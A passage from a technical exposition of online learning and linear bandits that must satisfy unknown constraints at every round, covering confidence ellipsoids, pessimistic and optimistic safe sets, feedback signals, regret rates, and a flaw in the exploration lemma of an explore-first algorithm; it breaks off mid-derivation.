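# Meeting unknown constraints at every round in online learning

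## The problem and what a guarantee at every round promises

Online learning is the part of machine learning in which a learner acts repeatedly and sees some consequence of each action before choosing the next. In the standard theory, the learner knows from the start which actions it may take. When the constraints are unknown, the learner must keep every action inside a safe set from the first round, while finding out where the set's boundary lies by acting. This is difficult because the best actions tend to lie on or near the boundary, which the learner should avoid while its estimate of the boundary is poor.

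Power grids supplied much of the motivation. Chaudhary and Kalathil (2021), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints*, give the example of demand management, where an operator must keep line flow and voltage within limits but typically does not know the line parameters that determine whether an action will breach them. In robotics, the unknown may be the robot's own dynamics, or the weight of its payload, an example from Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*. Similarly, a dosing trial must avoid toxic doses while it is still learning which doses are toxic. *Safety by Design* (2026), a paper on safe bandits with continuous actions, cites earlier bandit designs for dose-finding trials. This work is still only loosely connected to practice. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety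 Constraints*, had electricity demand pricing in mind but call their model an abstraction of such systems, and Chaudhary and Kalathil ran their simulations on a two-dimensional square.

### One round of play

The game lasts T rounds, and T is the horizon. Round t goes as follows.

1. The learner chooses an action x_t, a vector of d numbers, from a known convex set X. (A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.)
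2. The learner suffers the loss f_t(x_t) and then sees the function f_t.
3. The learner observes y_t = A x_t + w_t, where w_t is random noise with mean zero.

The action x_t is safe if A x_t ≤ b. Each row a of the matrix A, with its limit b, gives one constraint, aᵀx ≤ b. The learner knows b but not A, which stays fixed. To simplify the analysis, Chaudhary and Kalathil assume that b is known, which is often reasonable. For example, an operator may know a line's rated capacity exactly but not how much each customer's demand adds to the flow along it.

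When the losses f_t are convex and an adversary may choose them, the problem is online convex optimization with an unknown linear constraint. *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2024) assumes that the adversary may see all the learner's past actions, but not the current one, before picking f_t. After each round, the learner sees the entire loss function but only a noisy value of the constraint at the point where it acted.

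In a linear bandit, the learner also gets less feedback about the objective. The reward is an unknown linear function θᵀx that stays the same in every round, and the learner sees only a noisy value of it at the chosen action. The safe linear bandit adds a constraint. In *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (2019), for instance, the constraint has its own unknown vector, and the learner receives a noisy measurement of the constraint alongside the reward in every round.

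The yardstick for performance in both settings is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed action that satisfies the true constraint:

R_T = Σ f_t(x_t) − min Σ f_t(x), where both sums run from t = 1 to T and the minimum is over all x in X with Ax ≤ b.

For bandits, the usual definition of regret uses expected rewards instead of noisy ones. The comparison action must also be safe, so the constraint itself adds no regret. Regret comes from not knowing the constraint and the losses in advance. A method counts as learning here if R_T/T goes to zero as T grows, but the speed differs a good deal between methods. At a million rounds, T^{2/3} is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. Chaudhary and Kalathil proved regret of order T^{2/3} for their method. Hutchinson and colleagues later reached √T, up to logarithmic factors, under the same assumptions, so the larger rate comes from the early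 method rather than from the safety requirement.

### A one-dimensional example

A small example shows most of the mechanics. The action x is a number between 0 and 1 and the reward is x, so the learner wants x as large as possible. The constraint is a·x ≤ 0.5. The true a is 1, which makes 0.5 the best safe action, but the learner knows only that a is at most 2. After each play, the learner observes a·x plus noise with standard deviation 0.1.

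Before any data arrive, the learner can be sure only that actions with x ≤ 0.25 are safe, because 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. This is a one-dimensional version of how Amani and colleagues obtain their first safe set. They use a bound on the size of the unknown parameter to find a region of small actions that are safe for every admissible parameter. Sridharan and Yoo point out that learning without violations is impossible unless the learner starts with a set of actions known to be safe, and to learn anything useful from a safe starting action, the learner also needs some slack between that action's constraint value and the limit.

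Playing 0.25 costs the learner 0.25 in regret per round. To do better it has to rule out the larger values of a.

### What the probability 1 − δ covers

Since the feedback is noisy, no learner that moves beyond its initial certainty can be safe with probability one under, say, Gaussian noise. The guarantee that it can have is per-round feasibility: with probability at least 1 − δ, every action from round 1 to round T satisfies the constraint. In symbols,

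P(A x_t ≤ b for all t = 1, …, T) ≥ 1 − δ.

The words "for all t" are inside the probability, so the condition covers the whole run. If they were outside, the condition would be P(A x_t ≤ b) ≥ 1 − δ separately for each t, which is much weaker. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) defines its "stagewise" constraint in this weaker form, for a bandit whose expected reward must stay above a threshold. With T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the stagewise condition allows an average of up to 500 unsafe rounds per run, while the whole-run condition requires at least 95% of runs to have no unsafe rounds.

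It is useful to check whether a guarantee applies to any single round or to the entire sequence, because one paper can contain both kinds. In Sridharan and Yoo's paper, the propositions about the safe sets hold at any single round with probability 1 − δ, while the main theorem covers the entire sequence of actions with probability 1 − 3δ.

The probability in the guarantee is over the noise and any coin flips the learner makes. The losses need not be random, and an adversary may choose them. The guarantee concerns the true value A x_t, not the observation y_t. In the example, a learner that plays the safe action 0.46 will still see a reading above 0.5 in about a third of rounds. In the fraction δ of runs where the guarantee fails, it doesn't limit how many rounds are unsafe or how large the violations are.

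Hutchinson and colleagues also prove a guarantee in expectation, E[A x_t] ≤ b for every t. This differs in that it allows an occasional large violation if many other runs are cautious enough to offset it. They get it from the same algorithm by lowering the limit very slightly (by the smallest entry of b divided by T) and shrinking δ to match, so that the small margin offsets any violations in the runs where the confidence bounds fail. The older literature on cumulative constraint violation, the sum of the violations over all rounds, is even further from a guarantee at every round, because it lets the learner break the constraint while it learns as long as the total stays small.

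### Why an estimate of the constraint is not enough

Suppose the learner plays 0.25 a hundred times and estimates *a* by ordinary least squares. The standard error of the estimate is 0.1/√(100 × 0.25²) = 0.04. If the estimate is 0.96, the learner places the boundary at 0.5/0.96 ≈ 0.52, plays there because the reward rises with *x*, and breaks the constraint.

With symmetric noise, the estimate falls below the truth half the time, and each such error makes the learner violate the constraint. More data makes the violation smaller, but the chance of one stays at a half because an optimiser pushes to the edge of the estimated set. In higher dimensions, the optimum may sit in a corner formed by several constraints, and the learner then avoids a violation only if all of the errors fall on the safe side together. In Chaudhary and Kalathil's simulation, the region fitted by plain least squares still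 extended outside the true square in places after 10,000 exploratory rounds.

The learner can add a margin of error to its estimate, but a textbook confidence interval doesn't give a valid margin here. With two standard errors, the learner would treat a as possibly as large as 0.96 + 0.08 = 1.04. That interval is valid only at a single round fixed in advance, while the learner relies on its margin at every round. It also assumes that the choice of actions doesn't depend on the noise, which is false when the learner uses past readings to pick its next action. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011), note that several earlier authors made mistakes by overlooking this dependence. Their own construction solves both problems, and nearly all work on safe linear learning relies on it.

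### The confidence ellipsoid

Take a single constraint with unknown vector a. After t rounds the learner has actions x_1, …, x_t and readings y_s = aᵀx_s + w_s. The regularised least-squares estimate â is the vector that minimises

Σ (y_s − âᵀx_s)² + λ‖â‖²,

where λ > 0 is a number that the learner picks. The penalty makes the problem solvable even when the actions so far do not span all d directions. Setting the derivative to zero gives

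â = V⁻¹ Σ y_s x_s, with V = λI + Σ x_s x_sᵀ.

The matrix V records where the learner has played. It is large in directions the learner has tried often and equals λ in directions the learner has never tried.

Now substitute the model for y_s. Writing Z = Σ w_s x_s for the accumulated noise, a line of algebra gives â − a = V⁻¹Z − λV⁻¹a. The error has a part that comes from noise and a part that comes from the penalty, which pulls the estimate towards zero. For any action x, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the error in the predicted constraint value:

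|âᵀx − aᵀx| ≤ √(xᵀV⁻¹x) · (√(ZᵀV⁻¹Z) + √λ‖a‖).

If the learner knows a bound S on the length of the vector a, the penalty part is at most √λ S. The noise part is harder to bound, because Z depends on actions that depended on earlier noise.

The proof, in the extended version of *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, runs like this when one scales the noise to R = 1. Fix a vector u and consider the quantity

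M(u) = exp(uᵀZ − ½ Σ (uᵀx_s)²).

Each round multiplies M(u) by a new factor, and whatever the past has been, the expected value of that factor is at most 1. It makes no difference how the learner chose x_s, so long as it chose before seeing w_s. Hence M(u) has expectation at most 1, and this remains true at a random round, provided the rule for stopping there looks only at the past. Next, average M(u) over vectors u from a normal distribution with covariance I/λ. The integral has a closed form:

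M = (det(λI)/det V)^{1/2} · exp(½ ZᵀV⁻¹Z).

By Markov's inequality, M exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Rearranged, and with R put back, this says that

ZᵀV⁻¹Z ≤ 2R² log(det(V)^{1/2} / (δ det(λI)^{1/2})).

To cover all rounds at once, we stop at the first round where this inequality fails. The argument applies at that round as at any other, so the probability that the inequality ever fails is at most δ. We don't need to divide δ among the rounds or know T.

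What remains is to replace the determinant by something simpler. If no action is longer than L, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives det V ≤ (λ + tL²/d)^d. The result is the confidence ellipsoid: with probability at least 1 − δ, for all t at once, the true a lies in the set of vectors θ with √((θ − â)ᵀV(θ − â)) ≤ β_t, where

β_t = R√(d log((1 + tL²/λ)/δ)) + √λ S.

The symbols are these:

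- R measures the noise. The exact condition is that the noise is R-sub-Gaussian given the past, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation R. Bounded noise with mean zero in an interval of length 2R also qualifies.
- d is the dimension of the actions.
- t is the number of readings so far, and L is the largest possible length of an action.
- λ is the strength of the penalty.
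- S is the known bound on the length of a.
- δ is the allowed probability that the ellipsoid misses a at some round.

With m constraints, the learner builds one ellipsoid for each row of A and replaces δ with δ/m, so that all m hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ.

(A small point about the formula: the step from the determinant to this radius uses d ≥ 2. In one dimension, as in the running example, the version with the determinant is the one to compute.)

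The radius grows only like the square root of log t, while the entries of V grow like t in the directions that the learner keeps playing, so the ellipsoid shrinks only in those directions. If an action x is orthogonal to everything the learner has played, then âᵀx = 0 and √(xᵀV⁻¹x) = ‖x‖/√λ. Since β_t/√λ is at least S, the learner can certify nothing along x from the data that it could not already certify from the bound S.

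The theorem also assumes that R and S are true bounds, which the learner cannot determine from the data, and that the noise has mean zero given everything that came before. *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise* (2025) builds ellipsoids that hold at all rounds when the noise is dependent across rounds, with an extra term in the radius to account for the dependence.

### The pessimistic and the optimistic set

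The learner can now ask of any action whether it would be safe under every constraint vector still in the ellipsoid. That looks like infinitely many conditions, but the worst case has a formula. Write a candidate vector as θ = â + u with uᵀVu ≤ β². By Cauchy–Schwarz, uᵀx is at most β√(xᵀV⁻¹x), and the choice u = βV⁻¹x/√(xᵀV⁻¹x) attains this. With the usual shorthand ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} for √(xᵀV⁻¹x), the actions that are safe under every candidate form the pessimistic set

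{x : âᵀx + β‖x‖_{V⁻¹} ≤ b}.

The best case is the same calculation with u reversed. The actions that are safe under at least one candidate form the optimistic set

{x : âᵀx − β‖x‖_{V⁻¹} ≤ b}.

As long as the ellipsoid contains the true a, the pessimistic set lies inside the true safe set, and the optimistic set contains the true safe set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoids contain a at all rounds simultaneously, and then a learner that always plays from its current pessimistic set is safe at every round. This argument doesn't depend on how the learner tries to reduce its loss, so the safety proof holds for any strategy that plays only from the pessimistic set.

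The change of sign affects whether the set is convex. The left-hand side of the pessimistic condition is a linear function plus a norm, which is convex, so the pessimistic set is convex and a standard algorithm can project onto it, as Chaudhary and Kalathil do. The optimistic condition has a minus sign instead, so the optimistic set need not be convex. Hutchinson and colleagues use it anyway because it contains the best safe action, which the pessimistic set may well leave out.

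Sridharan and Yoo define both sets for any class of constraint functions, using the largest and smallest values at x among all functions that still fit the data. Linearity adds the closed formula. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) uses this formula for a network of learners whose reward must stay above a fraction of a baseline. It subtracts the margin from the estimate because the limit is a lower bound. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (2026) uses a pessimistic set to keep an unknown linear system within its constraints.

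In the running example, both sets are intervals that start at 0, and only their upper ends matter. Suppose that after 100 plays at 0.25 the data happen to be free of error, so the least-squares estimate of a is 1. A margin of two standard errors is 0.08, so the plausible values of a run from 0.92 to 1.08. Every x up to 0.5/1.08 ≈ 0.46 is then certified safe, and every x up to 0.5/0.92 ≈ 0.54 is possibly safe.

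That margin does not include the correction needed for it to hold at all rounds simultaneously. With the correction, using δ = 0.05, λ = 0.01 and S = 2 (which assumes a lies between −2 and 2), the margin widens to 0.22 and the certified limit drops to 0.41.

| Data and margin | Margin on a | Certified safe up to | Possibly safe up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plays, only a ≤ 2 | none | 0.25 | 1 |
| 100 plays at 0.25, two standard errors | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
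| 100 plays at 0.25, valid at all rounds | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 plays at 0.25, valid at all rounds | 0.025 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Much of the 0.22 is due to how crudely the penalty enters the radius, and the choice of λ matters. With λ = 1, the term √λ S alone is 2, about seven times the noise term, and a hundred plays would move the certified limit only from 0.25 to 0.29. With any fixed λ, the interval still shrinks toward 0.5 as the plays accumulate, but a learner that played 0.25 in all 10,000 rounds of the last row would have accumulated a regret of 2,500 by then.

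## What is constrained and what the learner can observe

The pessimistic set described above depends on the limit applying to the mean value A x_t and on the learner getting a noisy reading of that value after every action. Many applications differ on one of these points, which changes what the learner can certify and how fast it can learn.

### A limit on the mean cost or on the realised cost

Whether a limit on the mean is appropriate depends on where the noise comes from. If a sensor misreads the flow along a power line, the noise affects only the reading, and the true flow must stay within capacity. But if patients react differently to the same dose, a dose with acceptable average toxicity can still harm some of them, so the learner needs to limit the toxicity each patient actually experiences.

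*Safety by Design* studies this second case. In each round the learner sees a context X_t, a vector of d features such as a patient's test results, and chooses a dose α_t between 0 and 1. It then observes a reward and a cost:

R_t = g(α_t)(θᵀX_t + ξ_t), C_t = g(α_t)(μᵀX_t + ζ_t).

The vectors θ and μ are unknown, ξ_t and ζ_t are sub-Gaussian noise, and g is a known curve that rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1. Because g also multiplies the noise, a higher dose has a less predictable effect as well as a larger one. The constraint is P(C_t ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, and a dose α satisfies it if

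g(α)(μᵀX_t + κ√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where κ measures the cost noise. The learner replaces μᵀX_t with the largest value that its confidence ellipsoid allows, and picks the best remaining dose under an optimistic estimate of the reward. The ellipsoid has its own failure probability, separate from δ.

The regret is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, with a multiplier that grows like 1/τ when the limit τ is small. Learning is easy in this model because C_t/g(α_t) equals μᵀX_t plus noise of the same size at every dose. A tiny dose is as informative as a full one, so the learner never has to approach the limit to learn. If the sensor measured C_t with an error of fixed size, small doses would reveal almost nothing. The learner doesn't need to be given a safe starting action, because a dose of zero is always within the limit and the known bounds on μ and X_t guarantee that a range of small doses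 is safe too.

The regret bound does not contain δ, because the comparison policy must obey the same limit on the realised cost.

The guarantee on the realised cost holds for each round separately. To cover all T rounds together, the learner can replace δ with δ/T. With δ = 0.05 and T = 10,000, this raises the factor √(2 log(1/δ)) from 2.45 to 4.94. The effect on the allowed actions depends on whether the noise shrinks with the action. In the running example, suppose the noise of 0.1 is real variation in the cost and the learner already knows that a = 1. If the noise has a fixed size, the largest action the formula allows falls from 0.255 to 0.006 when the guarantee has to cover the whole run. If the noise shrinks with the action, as in the dosing model, the limit falls from 0.40 to 0.33.

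In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the realised cost exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24%, depending on τ, for a learner that limited only the mean. That learner was not built to control the realised cost, so the comparison mainly shows how much the two constraints differ. A second experiment used NASA data on battery ageing, with the current as the dose and the temperature as the cost. The parameters treated as true came from a linear model fitted to part of the data, so the experiment doesn't test whether a linear model is adequate.

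*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) uses a weaker constraint than a limit on each action's mean cost. The learner chooses a probability distribution over actions, and the constraint limits only the average cost under that distribution. A fair coin flip between an action with mean cost 0 and one with mean cost 1 meets a limit of 0.5 even though the second action exceeds it, so this constraint does not give per-round feasibility. The paper adopts it because the stricter version can make the learner overly conservative.

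### Noisy values of the constraints

For a single linear constraint, one noisy cost reading per round is all that the confidence ellipsoid needs. With this signal and a limit on each action's mean cost, Pacchiano and colleagues prove regret of order

(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) · d√T,

up to logarithmic factors, where r₀ and c₀ are the mean reward and cost of the safe starting action and rewards are at most 1. (They call τ − c₀ the safety gap, but in the terms used here it is the slack.) *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (2023) also reaches the √T rate with direct noisy readings.

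When there are m constraints and the learner gets a noisy reading of each, it chooses an action that lies in all m pessimistic sets. For linear losses and the same limit b on every constraint, Sridharan and Yoo obtain regret of order (md/b)√T, up to logarithmic factors.

*Stochastic Linear Bandits with Protected Subspace* (2020) points out that work on safe bandits typically assumes every action automatically gives such a reading, which makes the constraint very quick to learn. If the learner can instead measure only one of the m constraints per round and takes them in turn, each ellipsoid is based on 1/m as many readings, and the margins are wider by a factor of about √m.

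A single number that combines the constraints is harder to use. If it is the sum of the m constraint values, the learner can't certify each constraint separately without more information, such as knowing that no value is ever negative. With two constraints, for example, a sum of 0 could come from two values of 0 or from 3 and −3. If the number is the largest of the values, a low reading suggests that every constraint value is low at that point. But the maximum of several linear functions is not generally linear, so the closed formula for the pessimistic set no longer applies. Sridharan and Yoo's general definition of the set still applies because it works for any class of functions.

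### Alarms and complaints

Often the learner observes only whether something went wrong. An action x is safe when the constraint function f satisfies f(x) ≤ 0. Sridharan and Yoo consider a binary signal, an alarm that goes off with probability e^{f(x)}/(1 + e^{f(x)}). This probability is 50% at the limit, where f(x) = 0, and 27% at f(x) = −1, so an alarm doesn't prove a violation. But the learner knows the formula, so it can estimate f from the frequency of alarms. Logistic regression, the standard method for fitting probabilities of this form, replaces least squares, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. For linear constraints and losses, their general theorem gives regret of order √T if the total squared error of the regression grows only logarithmically with T.

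The rate in T does not reflect how little information each alarm provides. Near the limit, one yes-or-no signal is about as informative about f as a numerical reading with a noise standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation in the running example was 0.1, so the learner would need about 400 times as many rounds with yes-or-no signals, and the 100 plays at 0.25 would become roughly 40,000.

A label that is always correct is less useful for this purpose than the noisy alarm. Suppose the learner receives such a label, "safe" or "unsafe", after each action. If it plays only from its pessimistic set, every action it plays is safe under all the constraints it still considers possible, so it can predict that the label will be "safe". The label then rules out none of those constraints, and the pessimistic set never grows. The noisy alarm avoids this problem because its frequency changes with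 the distance to the limit, even well inside the safe set.

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) illustrates the same weakness. With numerical readings, the learner can be sure about almost all states except those near the boundary. With binary labels, it remains unsure about everything between the observed safe cluster and the observed unsafe one. One remedy is to get labels for actions without taking them. The paper's learner can query a labelling oracle, meant to represent human judgements of safety, and tries to query it rarely.

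Another option is to stop requiring safety at every round. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), each arm of a bandit has its own probability of causing damage, and the learner sees after each pull whether damage occurred. The learner keeps an arm as a candidate until it has evidence that the arm is unsafe. It therefore finds unsafe arms by pulling them, and the aim is to limit this exposure rather than prevent it.

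With several constraints, the signal may also be categorical, such as the index of one constraint. Sridharan and Yoo sketch a version in which the signal is index i with probability proportional to e^{f_i(x)}, so the most violated constraint is the most likely to be reported. They propose logistic regression here too and say that regret bounds follow, but they give no proof or explicit rate.

As stated, this signal can't show the learner whether an action is safe. It is always a complaint about one of the m constraints, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between the values f_i(x). If two constraints have values −0.4 and −0.2, both are satisfied, and the complaint is about the second with probability 0.55. That probability is the same if the values are 0.1 and 0.3, although both constraints are then broken. Trying other actions doesn't help when the constraints are linear,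 because adding the same vector to every row of the constraint matrix leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Adding a "no complaint" answer with a fixed weight of 1 would remove the ambiguity. The probability of a complaint about constraint i, divided by the probability of no complaint, would then be e^{f_i(x)}, so the learner could recover each value separately.

### Exact values and gradients

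For curved constraints, the learner cannot assume that a few parameters describe the whole boundary. It has to work out from measurements at one point what holds nearby, which requires a bound on how fast the constraint function g can change. (From here on, g is a constraint function, with g(x) ≤ 0 meaning safe.)

Suppose first that the learner sees the exact value g(x_t) and knows that the slope of g is nowhere steeper than K. It can then certify that every point within −g(x_t)/K of x_t satisfies the constraint. The radius of this ball shrinks to zero as x_t approaches the boundary.

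A gradient gives much more. If g is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, then every x that satisfies

g(x_t) + ∇g(x_t)ᵀ(x − x_t) + (L/2)‖x − x_t‖² ≤ 0

is safe. Completing the square shows that this set is also a ball, but its centre lies further inside the safe set. Even at the boundary, it has radius ‖∇g(x_t)‖/L.

For example, let the safe set be the unit disc, with g(x) = ‖x‖² − 1, and let the learner be at (0.9, 0), where g is −0.19. The slope is at most 2 on the disc, so the learner can certify a ball of radius 0.095 around this point from the value alone. With the gradient and a deliberately loose L = 4, the learner can certify a ball of radius 0.545 around (0.45, 0), which extends to 0.995 on the horizontal axis.

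A learner without gradients can estimate them from function values at several points. In *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Feedback* (Hutchinson and Alizadeh, 2024), the learner plays d + 1 points per round, x_t and the points a small step of length h from it along each axis. All of these points must be safe, and the learner sees the exact loss and constraint values at each. The differences between the values, divided by h, give a gradient estimate with error at most ½√d·L·h.

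They prove regret of order d√T with no violations. Since there is no noise, this holds with certainty rather than with probability 1 − δ. The constraint must be smooth and strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at no less than some known rate. The learner needs this rate to build its optimistic set. They had earlier obtained regret of order √T with exact gradients, under the same assumptions on the constraint.

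The assumption that readings are noise-free matters a great deal, because the step h in the paper's theorem shrinks at least as fast as 1/T. Noise of 0.1 in the readings would put an error of order 0.1·T into each coordinate of the estimated gradient.

### When the learner sees only the loss

With the signals above, the learner gets some reading of the constraint at the point where it acts. Amani and colleagues study a learner that gets no such reading. It chooses x_t and sees only the loss μᵀx_t plus noise, while the constraint is μᵀBx_t ≤ c. It knows the matrix B and the limit c but not μ, and it never observes μᵀBx_t. The loss readings still help because the same μ appears in the constraint, but the safety of x_t depends on the loss at a different point, Bx_t.

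A two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Let the actions be the points with |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, and let μ = (−1, 0.5) and c = 0.5. Let B be the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps the two coordinates. The loss is then −x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the constraint is 0.5x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5. The best action, (1, 0), has a loss of −1 and lies on the constraint's limit, so the safety gap is zero.

When the learner plays (1, 0), it observes μ₁ plus noise. This reading does not depend on μ₂, but (1, 0) is safe only if μ₂ ≤ 0.5. Readings from smaller actions along this axis do not depend on μ₂ either. If the learner knows only that μ has length at most 2, it can certify (0.25, 0) as safe at the start. However long it then plays along the axis, it learns only that μ₁ = −1. Given the length bound, μ₂ could still be as large as √3 ≈ 1.73, so the learner can certify nothing on the axis beyond about (0.29,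 0). Each round there adds about 0.71 to its regret. To learn about μ₂, it has to play an action such as (0, −0.25), which adds 0.875 per round.

The confidence ellipsoid gives a safety margin of β‖Bx‖_{V⁻¹} at x, whereas with direct feedback the margin would be β‖x‖_{V⁻¹}. With direct feedback, playing x always shrinks the margin at x, so the learner learns about the safety of the actions it wants to take. With a general B, playing x may not shrink the margin at x.

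If B is a multiple of the identity, each loss observation also measures the constraint. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) has this structure in its basic version, where the reward itself must stay above a fraction of a baseline. Pacchiano and colleagues say that their √T rate doesn't immediately carry over to the model of Amani and colleagues, except in special cases such as convex action sets with B equal to the identity.

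A similar difficulty arises without any safety constraint. In partial monitoring, a general framework for repeated decisions, the feedback may differ from the reward the learner wants. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause note in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) that optimism does not guarantee sublinear regret in every partial monitoring game.

The algorithm of Amani and colleagues, Safe-LUCB, therefore begins with deliberate exploration.

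1. For T′ rounds, it plays random actions from the set where ‖Bx‖ ≤ c/S. These are safe for every μ of length at most S, and they spread over all directions.
2. After that, it builds the ellipsoid and the pessimistic set anew in each round. It plays the action in that set with the lowest loss under the most favourable μ in the ellipsoid.

The length of the first phase depends on the safety gap, Δ = c − μᵀBx*, where x* is the best safe action. Once the learner has explored every direction enough, the uncertainty about μᵀBx* falls below Δ, and x* enters the pessimistic set and stays there. The number of rounds this takes is proportional to 1/Δ² and grows only logarithmically with T. From then on, the algorithm behaves like an ordinary linear bandit algorithm, and its total regret is of order √T up to a logarithmic factor.

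The learner has to know the gap Δ, or a positive lower bound on it, to set T′. If the gap is zero or unknown, x* may never enter the pessimistic set. Safe-LUCB then explores for about T^{2/3} rounds, and its regret is of the same order up to a logarithmic factor. So the better rate applies only when the unknown constraint does not bind at the optimum.

Amani and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the gap while it explores and stops exploring once the estimate allows. In a simulation with finitely many actions and a positive gap, its regret was lower than when assuming a gap of zero, but they did not prove a better regret rate for it. In another simulation, regret grew clearly faster when the algorithm skipped the exploration phase.

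They left open whether T^{2/3} can be improved when the gap is zero, and they gave no lower bound that accounts for the safety constraint. An appendix to *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* applies a later algorithm to the same model and matches the √T bound for a positive gap, but it does not address the zero-gap case. No later paper seems to have settled the question.

### Signals and regret rates compared

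The rates below omit logarithmic factors. The linear models also assume sub-Gaussian noise in numerical readings and a known bound on the unknown parameters.

| Signal in each round | Main assumptions | Method | Best regret found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy value of one constraint | Linear cost, limit on the mean | Optimism for the reward, pessimism for the cost (Pacchiano and colleagues) | d√T |
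| Noisy cost, limit on the realised cost | Linear cost, noise that scales with the dose | The same, with an added noise margin (*Safety by Design*) | d√T |
| Noisy value of each of m constraints | Linear constraints and losses | One confidence set per constraint (Sridharan and Yoo) | md√T |
| Noisy alarm | Known logistic formula, linear constraint and losses | Logistic regression (Sridharan and Yoo) | √T, if the regression error grows logarithmically |
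| Which constraint complained | Known formula; needs a "no complaint" answer | Logistic regression, as a sketch (Sridharan and Yoo) | No explicit rate |
| Exact values at d + 1 points | Smooth, strongly convex constraint; smooth losses | Estimated gradients (Hutchinson and Alizadeh) | d√T |
| Exact value and gradient | Smooth, strongly convex constraint | Gradient steps with optimistic and pessimistic sets (Hutchinson and Alizadeh) | √T |
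| Noisy loss only | Constraint μᵀBx ≤ c with known B; positive, known safety gap | Safe-LUCB (Amani and colleagues) | √T |
| Noisy loss only | The same, but the safety gap is zero or unknown | Safe-LUCB with longer exploration (Amani and colleagues) | T^{2/3} |

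## Exploring first and then optimising: how T^{2/3} regret arises

A learner that must find the boundary of the safe set and also reduce its losses can do one after the other. It first uses a block of rounds only to estimate the constraint, then builds a pessimistic set from the data and optimises inside that set for the remaining rounds. This explore-first design is easy to analyse because the set is known and fixed in the second phase, so standard results apply. Chaudhary and Kalathil used it in their algorithm, safe online projected gradient descent (SO-PGD), to prove the first regret bound for online convex optimisation in which the learner satisfies an unknown linear constraint at every round.

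### What SO-PGD assumes and does

The analysis rests on four assumptions.

- The losses f_t are convex, and their gradients have length at most G.
- The action set X is convex, closed and bounded. Actions have length at most L, and each row of the constraint matrix A has length at most S. The learner knows G, L and S.
- The noise in the constraint readings is R-sub-Gaussian given the past.
- The learner knows a safe starting action x^s and also its exact constraint values, b^s = Ax^s, which all lie strictly below the limits. It therefore knows the slack, Δ^s = min_i (b_i − b_i^s).

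The last assumption is the most demanding. Chaudhary and Kalathil defend it by noting that x^s is typically an action the operator already uses, so there will be plenty of past data for estimating b^s. The estimate will still have some error, which a cautious operator would subtract from the slack.

The algorithm has three steps.

1. In each of the first T_0 rounds, the learner plays x_t = (1 − γ)x^s + γζ_t. Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the ζ_t are independent random vectors with mean zero, length at most 1 and covariance σ²I.
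2. After round T_0, the learner computes one regularised least-squares estimate of each row of A, puts a confidence ellipsoid around each, and forms the pessimistic set.
3. From then on, it moves against the gradient of the latest loss and returns to the nearest point of the pessimistic set: x_{t+1} = Π(x_t − η∇f_t(x_t)), where Π denotes this projection and η is the step size.

The pessimistic set stays frozen after step 2. The learner continues to receive constraint readings but makes no use of them.

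The learner would gain no information by repeating x^s, since it already knows Ax^s. The random perturbations cover all directions equally, so the matrix V grows by at least γ²σ² per round, on average, in every direction. A concentration inequality for random matrices then shows that once T_0 exceeds (8L²/γ²σ²)·log(d/δ), the smallest eigenvalue of V is at least γ²σ²T_0/2 with probability 1 − δ. The learner then knows every part of the boundary to within an error of order 1/√T_0. It needs this accuracy everywhere because an adversary picks the losses, so it cannot tell in advance which part of the boundary will matter.

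### A missing condition in the safety of exploration

Chaudhary and Kalathil set γ = Δ^s/S, and their Lemma 1 states that every exploratory action is then safe. To check this, take the constraint with row a_i. Since ζ_t has length at most 1,

a_iᵀx_t = (1 − γ)b_i^s + γa_iᵀζ_t ≤ (1 − γ)b_i^s + γS = b_i^s + Δ^s − γb_i^s.

By the definition of slack, b_i^s + Δ^s is at most b_i, so the action is safe if the last term, −γb_i^s, is at most zero, that is, if b_i^s ≥ 0. The proof in Chaudhary and Kalathil's extended version drops this term. The lemma requires a non-negative constraint value at the starting action, or some other margin, and the four assumptions guarantee neither.

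The rule can fail when a constraint sets a lower limit. Suppose that x must be at least 1, or −x ≤ −1 in standard form. The learner starts from x^s = 2, where the constraint value is −2 and the slack is 1. If it knows only that S = 2, it sets γ = 0.5. With ζ_t equal to 1 or −1 at random, it plays 1 + 0.5ζ_t, so half of its exploratory actions are at 0.5, below the limit. The mixing rule moves the starting action towards the origin, from 2 to 1, which uses up all of the slack before the perturbation is added.

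Perturbing around the starting action avoids the problem. If the learner plays x_t = x^s + γζ_t, then

a_iᵀx_t ≤ b_i^s + γS = b_i^s + Δ^s ≤ b_i,

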